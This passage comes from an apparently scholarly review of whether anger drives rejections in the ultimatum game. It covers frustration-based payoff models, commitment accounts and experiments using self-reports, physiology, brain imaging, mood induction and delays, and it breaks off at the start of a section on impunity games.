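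Srivastava, Espinoza and Fedorikhin (2009), in *Coupling and Decoupling of Unfairness and Anger in Ultimatum Bargaining*, connect this chain to appraisal theory, which holds that particular judgements about a situation produce particular emotions, and that each emotion brings an urge to act in a certain way. Anger comes from judging that somebody else is responsible for a bad outcome, and it brings an urge to act against that person. Sadness is also unpleasant, but it doesn't come from blaming someone. The emotional-response explanation is therefore about anger, and other bad moods should not have the same effect.

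The simplest explanation of these results is that responders reject low offers out of anger. *The interpersonal effects of emotion on rejection of severely unfair ultimatum proposal* describes the common view that rejection is an emotional reaction that overrides purely economic considerations. On this view, the responder still prefers 2 to nothing and would accept it when calm. A rejection is therefore a kind of mistake, and doesn't show that the responder values the outcome in which both get nothing. The random mistakes in the logit model can never make a responder refuse money more than half the time, but anger pushes toward rejection, so an angry responder can refuse nearly every time.

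The weakness of this account is that it doesn't specify how angry someone has to be to give up $2, or $200, so it can fit almost any rate of rejection. In the Indian villages, refusals became rare as the stakes rose, so the cost of refusing must at least influence the decision, even when people are angry.

### Frustration as part of the payoff

Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith (2019), in *Frustration, aggression, and anger in leader-follower games*, wrote down a rule for this competition. They started from an old idea in psychology, that people become aggressive when something blocks them from getting what they expected. They define frustration as

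frustration = (payoff the player expected at the start) − (best payoff the player can still expect)

or zero if this is negative. The simplest version of their model, which they call simple anger, has a player choose the action with the highest value of

own payoff − θ × frustration × the other player's payoff

where θ is the player's sensitivity to anger. A player who isn't frustrated cares only about money, however large θ is. A frustrated player is willing to pay to reduce what the other player gets.

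A responder who expected 5 out of 10 and is offered 2 has a frustration of 3, because 2 is the most they can still get. Accepting would leave the proposer with 8, so it is worth 2 − θ × 3 × 8, or 2 − 24θ, to the responder. Rejecting leaves both with nothing and is worth 0, so the responder rejects if θ is above 1/12. A responder who expected only 3 has a frustration of 1, values accepting at 2 − 8θ, and rejects only if θ is above 1/4. Someone with a θ of 1/6 would therefore reject the offer if they had expected 5 and accept it if they had expected 3.

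| Offer out of 10 | Rejected if θ is above, having expected 5 | Rejected if θ is above, having expected 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.21 | never |
| 4 | 0.67 | never |
| 5 | never | never |

The expected payoff also depends on what the responder plans to do. Battigalli and colleagues show this with a small ultimatum game. Ann can offer an equal split, which gives her and Bob 2 each, or a greedy one, which gives her 3 and Bob 1 if he accepts and both of them nothing if he rejects. If Bob was certain of the equal split, his frustration at a greedy offer is 1, and he rejects it if θ is above 1/3. If he was certain of the greedy offer, he is not frustrated and accepts it whatever his θ. If he was unsure, planning to reject a greedy offer lowered the payoff he expected from the game. He is therefore less frustrated when the offer comes than if he had planned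 to accept it, and has less reason to reject it.

In one equilibrium of this game, Ann is greedy and Bob accepts because he expected it. If θ is at least 1/3, there is another in which Ann offers the equal split because Bob would be angry enough to reject anything less. Neither involves rejections, which occur in equilibrium only when Ann's choice is uncertain. With a θ of 1, for example, there is an equilibrium in which Ann is greedy half the time and Bob rejects a third of her greedy offers, so one game in six ends with nothing for either player. A higher θ makes greedy offers *more* frequent in this equilibrium, because Bob has to expect them often enough to limit his anger.

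Equilibrium also requires players to know each other's expectations, which strangers in a laboratory don't. Aina, Battigalli and Gamba (2020), in *Frustration and anger in the Ultimatum Game*, drop that requirement and assume only that responders do what is best for them given their own expectations. Rejections are then easy to explain, because some responders expected more than they got.

In Battigalli and colleagues' account, simple anger can fall on anyone, as when a handyman hits his thumb with a hammer and takes it out on his apprentice. In a second version, players blame only people whose actions cost them money, and in a third they also consider what the other person intended. The first two versions predict the same behavior in a two-player ultimatum game without chance, because the proposer is the only person to be angry with. They differ when a random device makes the offer and a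 real person collects the proposer's share. A disappointed responder still rejects under simple anger, but accepts if they blame only people who acted. Blount's responders, who rejected some chance offers but demanded more when a person made the offer, fall somewhere between the two.

The formula can't explain generosity, such as the gifts that dictators make, because frustration can only lower the weight a player puts on the other's payoff. It also implies that proposers care only about money, because they move first, before anything could disappoint them.

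The formula also predicts that many more people will refuse low offers when the stakes are higher, but in the Indian villages fewer did. If the sum becomes 1,000 times as large and people still expect half of it, the responder's payoff from accepting also becomes 1,000 times as large. So do frustration and the proposer's payoff, which makes the anger term a million times as large. The θ needed to refuse a fifth of the sum therefore drops from 1/12 to 1/12,000. To fit the village result, θ has to shrink as the sums grow, or the model has to measure frustration as a share of the money.

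### A temper that pays

A responder who angrily rejects an offer loses money, but proposers may avoid making low offers to someone they know is quick to anger. Economists usually credit this idea to Robert Frank, who wrote about it in 1987 and 1988. The threat to "reject anything below 5" becomes credible if proposers know that a low offer will make the responder furious. Anger works as a commitment because the responder can't calmly decide to drop it once the offer is made.

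Battigalli and colleagues proved a version of this for two-player games in which one player moves and the other responds. If the first player knows how prone to anger the responder is, and no two outcomes tie, then an anger-prone responder earns at least as much money in any equilibrium as a purely selfish one. This is because the first player gives up the most profitable move only if they fear punishment. The responder punishes only when frustrated, and that move can frustrate them only if they expected to earn more than it would bring them.

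In *Mental Equilibrium and Strategic Emotions*, Winter, Méndez-Naya and García-Jurado treat emotions themselves as something that players choose or that evolution selects for them. Each player has a money payoff and a "mental state", a utility function that governs how the player acts. The players' strategies form a mental equilibrium if they are a Nash equilibrium when the payoffs come from the mental states, and if no player could earn more money by having a different mental state while the other player's stays the same. For the ultimatum game, the first condition uses subgame-perfect equilibrium instead.

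An equal split of 10 can be a mental equilibrium when, for example, both players have a mental state in which ending up with less than 5 is worse than getting nothing. The responder then rejects any offer below 5. The proposer offers exactly 5, since a smaller offer would be rejected and a larger one would leave the proposer with less than 5.

Neither player could earn more with another temperament, so the equal split is a mental equilibrium. A responder who was easier to please would get at most 5, and one who insisted on 6 would get nothing, because the proposer would rather have no deal than keep 4. A greedier proposer would be refused, and a more generous one would keep less.

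When any temperament is possible, a responder's anger does not lead to an equal split unless the proposer is stubborn too. If the proposer cared only about money, the responder would do better by being angry enough to refuse any offer below 8, and the proposer would settle for 2.

The same argument works for any other division. If the responder refuses less than 3 and the proposer refuses to keep less than 7, the proposer keeps 7 and the responder gets 3. Mental equilibrium therefore predicts no particular split, and neither does ordinary Nash equilibrium. Winter and colleagues accept this because they are more interested in which emotions could support an outcome than in which outcome will occur.

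An earlier version of their paper, *Mental Equilibrium and Rational Emotions* (2012), gets a definite answer by allowing only mental states that fit Fehr and Schmidt's formula. A responder with a given α accepts no share smaller than α/(1 + 2α). This minimum rises with α, so the responder does best with the highest α allowed, while the proposer gains nothing from caring about inequality. If the highest α allowed is 1, the responder gets a third of the money. If it is 4, the highest value in Fehr and Schmidt's assumed population, the responder gets 44 percent. As the limit rises, the share approaches one half but never passes it, because a responder with half the money has no less than the proposer.

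So selfish evolution, or selfish choice, could produce both people who dislike being behind and offers close to those in experiments. The model explains the variety among responders less well, because it predicts that all of them have the highest α. It also predicts no rejections, so under the commitment account each rejection in the laboratory must be a case where the threat failed.

The account depends on people being able to tell who has a temper. Suppose proposers offer 5 to anyone who looks hot-tempered and 2 to anyone who looks placid, and judge correctly with probability *p*. A hot-tempered responder refuses the 2 and so earns 5*p* on average. A placid one accepts everything and earns 2*p* + 5(1 − *p*). The hot-tempered responder earns more only if *p* is above 62.5 percent. If proposers are just guessing (*p* = 50 percent), the hot-tempered responder earns 2.5 and the placid one 3.5.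 Winter and colleagues find a similar threshold for a prisoner's dilemma in which some players cooperate with anyone they take to be cooperative. In their example, such players survive in equilibrium only if people read each other correctly more than about 69 percent of the time.

People may be able to predict, to some extent, who will reject a greedy offer. Aina and colleagues describe a 2017 study by van Leeuwen and others in which observers looked at photographs of responders taken before the responders knew anything about the game. The observers were better than chance at identifying those who later rejected greedy offers.

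In most ultimatum experiments, though, the players never see each other, and anger can't influence the offer. Winter and colleagues suggest that emotions in such games come from evolution or long-standing social norms, and that people bring them into the laboratory whether or not they are useful there. They suggest that emotions are more flexible in face-to-face dealings, where people become angry when it benefits them. They imagine a traveller whose flight is cancelled. If the other passengers leave quietly, the traveller does too. But if an acquaintance reports getting a seat on another flight by being very assertive, the traveller soon becomes genuinely angry.

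### What anger predicts that fairness doesn't

The wounded-pride account and the frustration model give different answers in several situations where inequity aversion predicts no change at all, or no rejections.

| Situation | Anger overrides self-interest | Frustration model | Inequity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responder expected a better offer | More rejections, if the offer feels more insulting | More rejections | No change |
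| Responder has to wait before answering | Fewer rejections | Fewer, in an extension to longer games | No change |
| Responder answers in advance, by the strategy method | Fewer rejections | Fewer rejections | No change |
| Responder is already angry about something else | More rejections | No change, unless θ rises | No change |
| Rejecting doesn't cost the proposer anything | Rejections may continue | No rejections | No rejections |

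Only the frustration model makes expectations a direct cause of rejection. It fits well with the experiments by Sanfey and by Vavra and colleagues, in which people refused more offers after learning to expect better ones. These results don't prove the model, because expectations may also affect how people judge the proposer's intentions, and Rabin's model can explain rejections as responses to bad intentions, without anger. Both the frustration model and Rabin's model predict that responders will care what else the proposer could have offered.

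If anger leads responders to reject unequal splits, and anger fades, they should be more likely to accept after a delay. A responder who dislikes only the inequality should give the same answer, because the split is just as unequal ten minutes later. The original frustration formula covers only two-stage games and doesn't account for the passage of time, but Battigalli and his co-authors have extended the theory to longer games.

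In the frustration model, responders who answer by the strategy method decide before any offer has disappointed them, so their anger is zero and any rejections must come from another motive. Aina and colleagues therefore predicted that people facing an actual greedy offer would reject more often, and found that they did. Their second prediction, that making the fair alternative more generous would increase those rejections, failed. They concede that people may imagine being angry when they plan their answers, but think imagined anger would have a weaker effect than real anger. Contrary to the first prediction, Chen and Schonger's online responders accepted less often when deciding in advance.

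The two accounts differ more clearly on mood. If anger overrides self-interest, a feeling brought into the game from elsewhere (an incidental emotion) could make a responder more likely to reject an offer. Giving responders something else to blame for how they feel should also weaken the effect of an unfair offer. Srivastava and colleagues took this idea from a 1978 experiment by Younger and Doob, in which the experimenters' assistant deliberately annoyed the participants. Those who believed that a pill was making them angry (it was a placebo) retaliated less.

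In the frustration formula, a film clip changes neither the money a responder expected nor the money on offer, so it matters only if it raises θ. But a clip that makes people gloomier about their prospects could reduce rejections, because they would expect less and so be less frustrated.

In an impunity game, a proposer who offers 2 keeps 8 whether or not the responder accepts. A responder who expected 5 therefore values accepting at 2 − 24θ and rejecting at 0 − 24θ. Accepting is better by 2 for any θ, so under this formula nobody rejects. A responder with wounded pride might still refuse, since taking the money could feel humiliating. The commitment account also allows refusals if the disposition to get angry is so automatic that it operates even where it can't deter anyone, which is how *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* interprets refusals in such games.

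### A rival to social preferences, or their source?

The frustration model involves a social preference, since a frustrated player wants the other player's payoff to be smaller. It is an alternative to inequity aversion, though the two can be almost impossible to tell apart in ordinary ultimatum games.

Suppose the responder expects exactly half of the 10 units and receives an offer of *x*. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the responder rejects if *x* is less than 2α(5 − *x*). Under simple anger, the responder rejects if *x* is less than θ(5 − *x*)(10 − *x*). These are the same rule when

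α = θ × (10 − *x*)/2

For an offer of 2, α equals 4θ, and for an offer of 4 it equals 3θ. An economist who fitted α to this person's choices would get a fairly stable number and might conclude that the person disliked inequality, when they only disliked being disappointed. If the same person had expected 3, the α that fits their response to an offer of 2 would be a third as large, though their temper hadn't changed.

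On this view, α reflects anger among people who expect equal offers. Responders in Pittsburgh and among the Machiguenga could be equally prone to anger and differ only in what they were used to. Unlike inequity aversion, this explanation also predicts that people who move to a place with different customs will change their responses to offers as their expectations change.

But the model doesn't explain where the expectations come from. In Ann and Bob's game, people could expect greedy offers or fair ones, and either expectation can sustain itself. Perhaps people expect equal offers because they think equal offers are right, in which case a concern for fairness comes first and anger enforces it. Battigalli and colleagues allow for this possibility. They measure frustration only in money, but they note that people may also become angry over unfairness that costs them nothing, as some American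 voters did about the 2008 bank bail-out.

Frustration could at most explain the half of Fehr and Schmidt's formula that deals with being behind. It can't explain why some people give up money when they are ahead. Battigalli and colleagues think people probably have a mixture of motives, and in Aina and colleagues' model a responder can be both averse to inequality and prone to anger. If people do have mixed motives, a useful experiment would measure how much rejections change when the responder's expectations or feelings change and the money stays the same.

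## Do feelings cause people to reject offers?

Most studies of emotion in the ultimatum game record what responders feel and test whether it correlates with their decisions. A smaller number change the feeling, or the chance to act on it, while keeping the money the same. Only the second kind can show that a feeling causes rejections, because a low offer may cause both anger and rejection without the anger causing the rejection. For example, a responder who dislikes getting less than the proposer, as in Fehr and Schmidt's model, may be angry about a low offer but would still reject it once calm.

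The table lists the main kinds of study, from the least to the most direct test of whether anger causes rejections.

| What researchers do | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|
| Record feelings or bodily signals and compare them with decisions | Dislike of the offer causes both |
| Study brain damage, or alter the brain with drugs or magnetic stimulation | The change also affects judgement, self-control or the appeal of money |
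| Make responders wait, answer in advance or send a message | Waiting gives time to think, and a message can itself punish |
| Put responders in a mood before the offer arrives | The mood changes what people notice, or hints at what the researchers want |
| Change the anger that the offer itself provokes | Participants still guess what the researchers want |

### What responders report

Early evidence that anger leads to rejections came from questionnaires such as Pillutla and Murnighan's, in which reported anger predicted rejections better than judged unfairness did. *Heartbeat and Economic Decisions* describes a later survey in which Bosman, Sonnemans and Zeelenberg asked responders to rate nine emotions. Unpleasant feelings were stronger when the offer was smaller, and also when the responder had expected more, as the frustration model implies.

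An unequal split can make people envious as well as angry. To separate the two feelings, Pfister and Böhm (2012), in *Responder Feelings in a Three-Player Three-Option Ultimatum Game*, added a third person who also received a share. The responder could accept, reject in a way that cost the proposer their money, or reject in a way that cost the third person theirs. In the first of two experiments, 127 students responded to six such offers from a pot of €100. Rejections almost always cost the proposer their money, and were associated with anger. Responders also felt envy when the third person got more than they did, but they hardly ever acted on it. So a bad feeling alone is not enough to make people reject, whatever the effect of anger.

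*I'm Worth More than That* (Dunn, Makarova and colleagues, 2010) found a much weaker link between anger and refusal. Its 44 adult participants answered 20 offers of a share of £10, then rated from 0 to 100 how angry each kind of offer had made them. They refused 55 percent of the unfair offers, though their average anger at an unfair offer from a person was only 33. Angrier people refused slightly more often, but the correlation was just 0.09, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.29 after the researchers adjusted for how prone each person was to unpleasant feelings. With so few people, a correlation of 0.09 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4.

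Temperament predicted rejections better. People who usually felt strong, proud and determined refused more unfair offers, and people who often felt scared or distressed refused fewer. Dunn and colleagues suggest that cheerful people think they are worth more than the offer, while gloomier people resign themselves to it. This fits the pride part of the wounded-pride account better than the idea that rejecters can't control bad moods.

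Asking people how angry they are may suggest to them that they ought to be angry. Heffner and FeldmanHall (2022), in *A probabilistic map of emotional experiences during competitive social interactions*, avoided asking this directly. Their 715 ultimatum game players reported how they felt about each offer by choosing a point on a square grid, with one axis running from unpleasant to pleasant and the other from calm to intense. Participants had earlier placed 20 words, such as "angry" and "happy", on the same grid, and a neural network used these placements to learn which words best matched each point.

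The feelings that people reported before rejecting offers most resembled sadness (13.5 percent), disappointment (12.8 percent) and disgust (12.5 percent). Anger ranked fifth, at 10.3 percent. It ranked first only for the worst offer, 5 cents out of a dollar, where it was nearly tied with sadness and disgust.

These percentages depend on a rough translation from points on a grid into emotion words. The network chose the right word for 36 percent of the test points, against 5 percent for guessing, and the grid's two dimensions don't capture blame, which separates anger from sadness in appraisal theory. When the researchers matched each person's feelings to that person's own placement of the words, disgust, disappointment and anger were close together, at 9.4, 8.2 and 8.0 percent. The results are evidence against the idea that responders reject offers in a rage, but they are consistent with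 quiet resentment. They also fit the frustration model better than the wounded-pride account, because what Battigalli and colleagues call frustration is close to what most people call disappointment.

Heffner, Son and FeldmanHall, in *Emotion Prediction Errors Guide Socially Adaptive Behavior*, measured disappointment in feeling as well as in money. In four studies with 1,016 people, they compared how people expected to feel with how they did feel, and the money they expected with the money on offer. Each gap contributed separately to decisions to punish or forgive. Heffner, Frömer and colleagues, in *Separable neural signals for reward and emotion prediction errors*, later found separate signals for the two gaps in recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG). If this is right, a formula that counts only money leaves out part of what responders react to. But people who feel worse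 than they expected may also differ in other ways, so these studies can't show that the feeling caused their decisions.

In *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability*, Gröndal, Ask and Winblad (2024) made the game more provoking by adding messages to the offers. The 143 adults in the study answered 30 offers, and the least fair came with insults such as "come on, loser!!!" People who described themselves as prone to anger rejected more offers, but irritable people did not, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Because the insults got worse as the offers did, the design can't separate anger at the offers from anger at the insults.

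### Skin and brain

Skin conductance rises when people sweat slightly, as they do when something excites or upsets them. It measures how strong a reaction is, but not whether the reaction is anger, fear or delight. In 2006, van 't Wout and colleagues recorded it in 30 students playing as responders. Skin conductance was higher for unfair offers and was associated with rejecting them, but only when the offers came from people rather than a computer.

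Civai, Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2010), in *Are irrational reactions to unfairness truly emotionally-driven?*, tested whether people would still reject offers when the money was not theirs. They told 34 Italian volunteers that a person in the next seat was proposing how to split €10, though a computer produced the offers. The volunteers answered for themselves in some rounds and for the next participant in others. They rejected 36 percent of offers for themselves and 38 percent for the next participant. Only the rejections for themselves came with a strong bodily reaction. For offers of €1, skin conductance before a rejection was 0.56 standard deviations above the person's own average, compared with 0.04 before an acceptance. Before a rejection for the next participant, it was slightly below average.

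So people can reject unfair offers without being worked up, but emotion may still play a part. Rejecting an offer for someone else cost the volunteers nothing, so a mild feeling might have been enough. They did rate a €1 offer to somebody else as unpleasant, though less so than one to themselves. Responders who must give up their own money to reject an offer may need a stronger feeling.

In *Why humans deviate from rational choice* (2011), Johannes Hewig and colleagues recorded participants' skin conductance, EEG and ratings of their feelings. All three measures helped predict who would reject a split of 10 to 2, but the study had only 12 participants. Rodrigues, Weiß and colleagues repeated it with 105 people in *Electrophysiological correlates of why humans deviate from rational decision‐making* (2024). They specified in advance six results that would count as a successful replication.

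Three of the six predictions held. People rejected unfair offers more often and rated them as more unpleasant, and a brain wave linked to attention was largest for the most unfair and the fairest offers. Skin conductance did not predict rejection. A second brain signal, a dip in voltage that researchers associate with outcomes worse than expected, should have been smallest after fair offers, but it was smallest after the lowest offer. Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that the responders may already have been looking forward to punishing the proposer.

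The sixth target was that ratings, skin conductance and the voltage dip would together explain at least half of the differences between people in how often they rejected the 10 to 2 split. They explained 18 percent, and the ratings alone explained 14 percent. Under the rule the researchers had set, missing any one target meant that the full replication had failed. The failure for skin conductance is hard to interpret because, for most offers, one reading from a person did not predict the next. The stakes were also small, at 12 cents per split. The results still support the finding that people who feel worse about an offer are somewhat more likely to refuse it, which the questionnaires had already shown.

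Brain imaging once seemed to offer better evidence than self-reports. In 2003, Alan Sanfey and colleagues scanned 19 people as they decided whether to accept offers. The anterior insula, part of the cortex, was more active when offers were unfair, and its activity was stronger for offers that people went on to reject. Earlier studies had found that the insula responds to disgust and anger, so many readers concluded that people who reject offers are angry or disgusted.

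To infer disgust from activity in the insula, we need to know how often people are disgusted when the insula is active. Experiments on disgust instead measure how often the insula is active when people are disgusted. Suppose the insula responds in 80 percent of situations that involve anger or disgust and in 40 percent of those that don't, and that both kinds of situation are equally common. Activity in the insula then raises the probability of anger or disgust from 50 to 67 percent, because 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67. If the insula responded equally often in both kinds of situation, its activity wouldn't change the probability.

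The insula also responds to other things. *The Influence of Emotion on Fairness-Related Decision Making* (2017), a review of this research, notes growing evidence that it detects violations of norms, and someone can notice a violation without being upset by it. When Corradi-Dell'Acqua and other members of Civai's group ran their task in a scanner, the left anterior insula was active during rejections both for oneself and for another person. A region further forward, in the medial prefrontal cortex, was active only in rejections for oneself. The insula was therefore active both in rejections that came with strong bodily arousal and in those that came without it. *A review of neuroeconomic gameplay in psychiatric disorders* adds that, across many scanning studies, areas related to emotion, deliberate thought and reward all respond to unfair offers. We would expect this if responders weighed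 several things at once, so we can't use it to choose between the explanations.

### Drugs, stimulation and brain damage

Researchers can also alter brain activity instead of only recording it. In *Limbic Justice*, a 2011 study, people who took a tranquilliser rejected 19 percent of offers, while people who took a placebo rejected 38 percent. Both groups judged the offers equally unfair. The drug also weakened the response to unfair offers in the amygdala, which is involved in fast emotional reactions, but not in the insula. These results support the wounded-pride account's distinction between judging an offer unfair and reacting to it. But tranquillisers can also make people more passive, and accepting an offer may take less effort than rejecting it.

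Molly Crockett and colleagues reported in 2008 that 20 volunteers rejected more unfair offers after a treatment that lowered their serotonin, a chemical messenger that helps regulate emotion. However, the treatment did not measurably change their mood or their judgements of fairness. It may have made anger harder to restrain, or revenge more appealing, without making anyone feel angrier beforehand.

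Two brain studies suggest that self-control can make people either less or more likely to reject unfair offers. Michael Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found in 2007 that seven patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, rejected more unfair offers than other people. Dunn and colleagues point out that such patients often have difficulty controlling anger. In a 2006 experiment with 52 people, Daria Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, another area at the front of the brain, which helps people override impulses. Participants then accepted more unfair offers, even though they still called them unfair. The impulse they needed to override seems to have been the wish to take the money.

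Studies of differences between healthy people also disagree. *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making* (De Neys, Novitskiy and colleagues, 2011) found that people who were better at holding back a response in a separate test accepted unequal splits more often. In the replication by Rodrigues and colleagues, people with more of a brain rhythm associated with cognitive control rejected more offers. Both accepting and rejecting seem able to take effort, perhaps depending on which answer comes to a person first. This evidence does not clearly support the popular idea that people reject offers because anger overcomes reason.

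### Waiting, writing and answering in advance

Aina and colleagues list experiments that fit the prediction that people accept more offers after a wait. In one from 2011, by Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel, responders accepted fewer than 20 percent of low offers straight away, but 60 to 80 percent after about ten minutes. This is one of the largest effects in these games of any treatment that doesn't change the payoffs. Jörg Oechssler and colleagues tested a 24-hour wait in a large online experiment in 2015. Responders rejected unfair offers less often after the wait when playing for lottery tickets with large prizes, but not when playing for ordinary sums of cash.

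Inequity aversion can't explain why waiting would change a responder's decision. Fading anger could, but responders may also use the wait to reconsider what the money is worth to them, or to remember that they'll never meet the proposer. Studies that only delay the answer therefore can't separate the effect of calming down from the effect of thinking longer.

Rejecting an offer may also be a responder's only way to tell the proposer off. Erte Xiao and Daniel Houser (2005) let some responders write the proposer a message, sent along with their decision. These responders rejected unfair offers significantly less often than those who could not write. They seem to have had less need to give up money to express their anger because they could put it into words. A formula such as Rabin's could also explain the result if a scolding is itself a punishment, and one that costs the responder less than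 rejecting the offer. On that reading, responders want to hurt or correct the proposer and need not be angry. The experiment shows that responders care about more than the final split, but it doesn't show what they feel.

The frustration model makes a more specific prediction because it specifies when anger can arise. Aina and colleagues tested it with 352 students at Bocconi University in Milan, who played once in anonymous pairs. The proposer chose between a fair allocation, which took effect at once, and a greedy offer, which the responder could accept or reject. The fair allocation gave the responder €8 in half of the versions and €11 in the others, while the proposer's payoff and the greedy offer stayed the same. Some responders saw the proposer's choice before they answered. Others used the strategy method, saying in advance how they would respond to a greedy offer, so they had not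 yet been disappointed when they decided.

| Share who accepted the greedy offer | Fair allocation paid responder €8 | Fair allocation paid responder €11 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered in advance | 73% of 33 | 79% of 33 |
| Faced the offer | 51% of 35 | 57% of 37 |

In the Milan experiment, people who faced the offer were 21 or 22 percentage points less likely to accept it than people who answered in advance (p = 0.008). Inequity aversion predicts no difference between the groups, though it could explain why more than a fifth of those who answered in advance also rejected the offer. In Chen and Schonger's online experiment, the gap was about as large but in the opposite direction, so the Milan result is not secure on its own.

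Raising the fair payoff to €11 should have lowered acceptance among those who faced the offer, but acceptance was 5 percentage points higher. This is only weak evidence against the prediction. The increase in frustration was probably small. Responders on average thought there was a 54 percent chance of the fair allocation in both versions, so the extra €3 raised their expected payoff by only about €1.60. With about 36 responders in each group, the results are also compatible with anything from an 18-point fall in acceptance to a 28-point rise.

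Aina and colleagues offer another explanation. When the fair allocation gave the responder €8, it was an equal split, so a greedy proposer was turning down the most obviously decent option. When it gave the responder €11, the proposer would have got less than the responder, and people might forgive a proposer for not wanting that. Moral outrage may therefore have fallen as frustration rose. Men rejected more often in the €11 version and women less often, but the researchers had not designed the study to compare men and women and warn against relying on the pattern.

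Before the game, Aina and colleagues asked each responder how many of the ten other proposers in the room would choose the fair allocation. Among responders who faced a greedy offer, those who rejected it had expected 62 percent of proposers to be fair on average, compared with 42 percent for those who accepted. The gap was similar, 67 percent against 51, among responders who answered in advance. Under the model, expectations should not matter for that group, so the gap may not be due to frustration. The link between expectations and rejection was somewhat stronger among those who faced the offer, but the difference between the two groups could easily be chance (p = 0.12). The researchers also did not assign expectations at random. People who think greed is unacceptable may both expect others to be fair and refuse those who aren't, which would produce the same correlation without any anger.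 The experiments in which Sanfey and Vavra changed what responders expected are better evidence on this point.

When responders decided after seeing the offer, proposers expected 70 to 73 percent of them to accept a greedy one, but only 51 to 57 percent did. These proposers also chose the fair allocation no more often than proposers whose responders had answered in advance. Anger can't win responders better offers if proposers underestimate it, and in this anonymous setting it cost both sides money.

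Aina and colleagues also describe Emil Persson's (2018) test of the frustration model, in which chance and another player together determined whether someone did badly. Players whose payoffs fell short of their expectations felt worse, as the model predicts, but they didn't punish more. Bad luck provokes people differently than a greedy proposer does, so the result is mainly evidence about simple anger, which can be directed at anyone.

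### Moods from elsewhere

Experiments that induce a mood change what people feel, so they can test whether anger from outside the game also makes people reject offers. Liu, Chai and Yu (2016), in *Negative incidental emotions augment fairness sensitivity*, showed Chinese students a photograph of a face for three seconds before each offer. The students had to remember whether the face was a man's or a woman's, to make sure that they looked.

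In the experiment on anger and fear, 68 people rejected 36 percent of all offers after seeing an angry face and 33 percent after seeing a neutral one. The difference came from unfair offers, as people hardly ever reject fair ones.

| Face shown before the offer | Unfair offers rejected | Neutral comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 53% | 48% |
| Disgusted | 52% | 48% |
| Fearful | 51% | 48% |
| Sad | 51% | 48% |

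The figures for disgust and sadness come from another experiment with 83 people. All four differences were statistically significant, and a third experiment found no such increase for happy or surprised faces. Each person saw 12 unfair offers after each kind of face, so the angry faces caused about six extra rejections for every ten people. The size of the offer mattered far more. The same 68 people rejected 77 percent of offers of about 15 percent of the money and 25 percent of offers of about 35 percent.

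This is weak support for a special role for anger, because fear and sadness, which don't involve blaming anyone, had nearly as large an effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that any unpleasant feeling draws attention to the bad side of an offer. It's also unclear how much the participants felt, because the researchers asked them after the game how angry or sad the faces looked, not how angry or sad they had felt. Glimpsing an angry face is very different from being angry, so a stronger mood might have a bigger effect.

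Film clips, pictures and smells should produce stronger feelings, but studies using them have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues report that disgusting pictures raised rejections in one experiment, while a disgusting smell lowered them in another. Sad film clips raised rejections in two studies, but a third found no effect. Eduardo Andrade and Dan Ariely found that angry responders rejected more than happy ones, but that could be because anger raised rejections or because happiness lowered them. In *Influences of State and Trait Affect on Behavior, Feedback-Related Negativity, and P3b*, Riepl, Mussel and colleagues (2016) found that happy film clips made people accept more very unfair offers, so happiness may account for part of the gap. But the 2017 review cites an experiment by Katia Harlé and Sanfey in which angry and amused moods raised acceptance, while disgust and serenity lowered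 it.

Responders can also use the proposer's emotions as information. In *The interpersonal effects of emotion on rejection of severely unfair ultimatum proposal*, 48 students in Padua responded to an offer of 15 chips out of 100. If they rejected it, each side would get a consolation prize, but the students didn't know how large the proposer's was. They rejected the offer much less often when a note from the proposer seemed happy about how things were going. The students had used the proposer's mood to guess the size of that prize. If the proposer was happy, the prize might be large, and a rejection would hardly hurt. The groups had only about 16 students each, but the same problem could affect studies that show responders emotional faces, since a face may change what responders believe as well as what they feel.

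### Changing the anger that the offer provokes

The clearest test would change only the responder's anger and keep the offer, and everything the responder knows about it, the same. Srivastava and colleagues came close by leading some responders to believe that an unrelated event was causing their anger. These responders rejected fewer unfair offers, as Pfister and Böhm report. No formula based on the final payoffs predicts this, because the payoffs were the same. A wish to punish bad intentions doesn't predict it either, unless people judge a proposer's intentions partly by how angry they feel. The disgusting smell that lowered rejections may have worked in the same way, if responders blamed the room for a feeling that the offer had caused.

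Another approach is to ask people to control their anger. In *Self-regulation in ultimatum bargaining*, Kirk, Gollwitzer and Carnevale (2011) gave some participants, before they received any offers, the goal of staying calm. These participants accepted more unfair offers than those without that goal. The instruction doesn't mention money, but some participants may have accepted unfair offers to follow it, because they thought a calm person would accept.

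Insults produce much stronger anger than faces or films. In *The Effects of Intrapersonal Anger and Its Regulation in Economic Bargaining*, a study of 87 people, participants gave a speech that another player then criticised. They later accepted fewer offers from that player than from one who had not criticised them, whether the offers were fair or unfair. They also offered the critic less, $2.85 on average against $4.06. This shows that people will give up money to punish someone who has offended them, but because the offence here had nothing to do with the split, it doesn't show that a low offer alone would offend them enough to do so.

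The same experiment compared two ways of dealing with the anger. Some participants reappraised the criticism, which means thinking about it differently, and others distracted themselves from it. Those who reappraised made more generous offers to both the critic and the neutral player, averaging $3.90 compared with $3.41. Reappraisal works most directly on anger, but its effect on whether people accepted offers was only marginally significant.

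## Do people still reject when rejection cannot hurt the proposer?

Experimenters can change what a rejection does instead of what responders feel. In the ultimatum game, rejecting an offer of 2 out of 10 leaves both players with nothing, which closes the gap of 6 between them. In the impunity game, the proposer still keeps the 8, so rejecting the offer widens the gap to 8.

Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, accepting is worth 2 − 6α and refusing is worth −8α, so accepting is better by 2 + 2α. Responders who mind being behind more therefore have more reason to accept. Responders who want to punish a stingy proposer have no reason to refuse either, because refusing takes nothing from the proposer. But anger that overrides self-interest should cause refusals about as often as in the ultimatum game, since the offer is just as insulting. So if refusals nearly disappear in the impunity game, such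 anger can't be the main cause of refusals in the ultimatum game.

### Refusing when nobody will know

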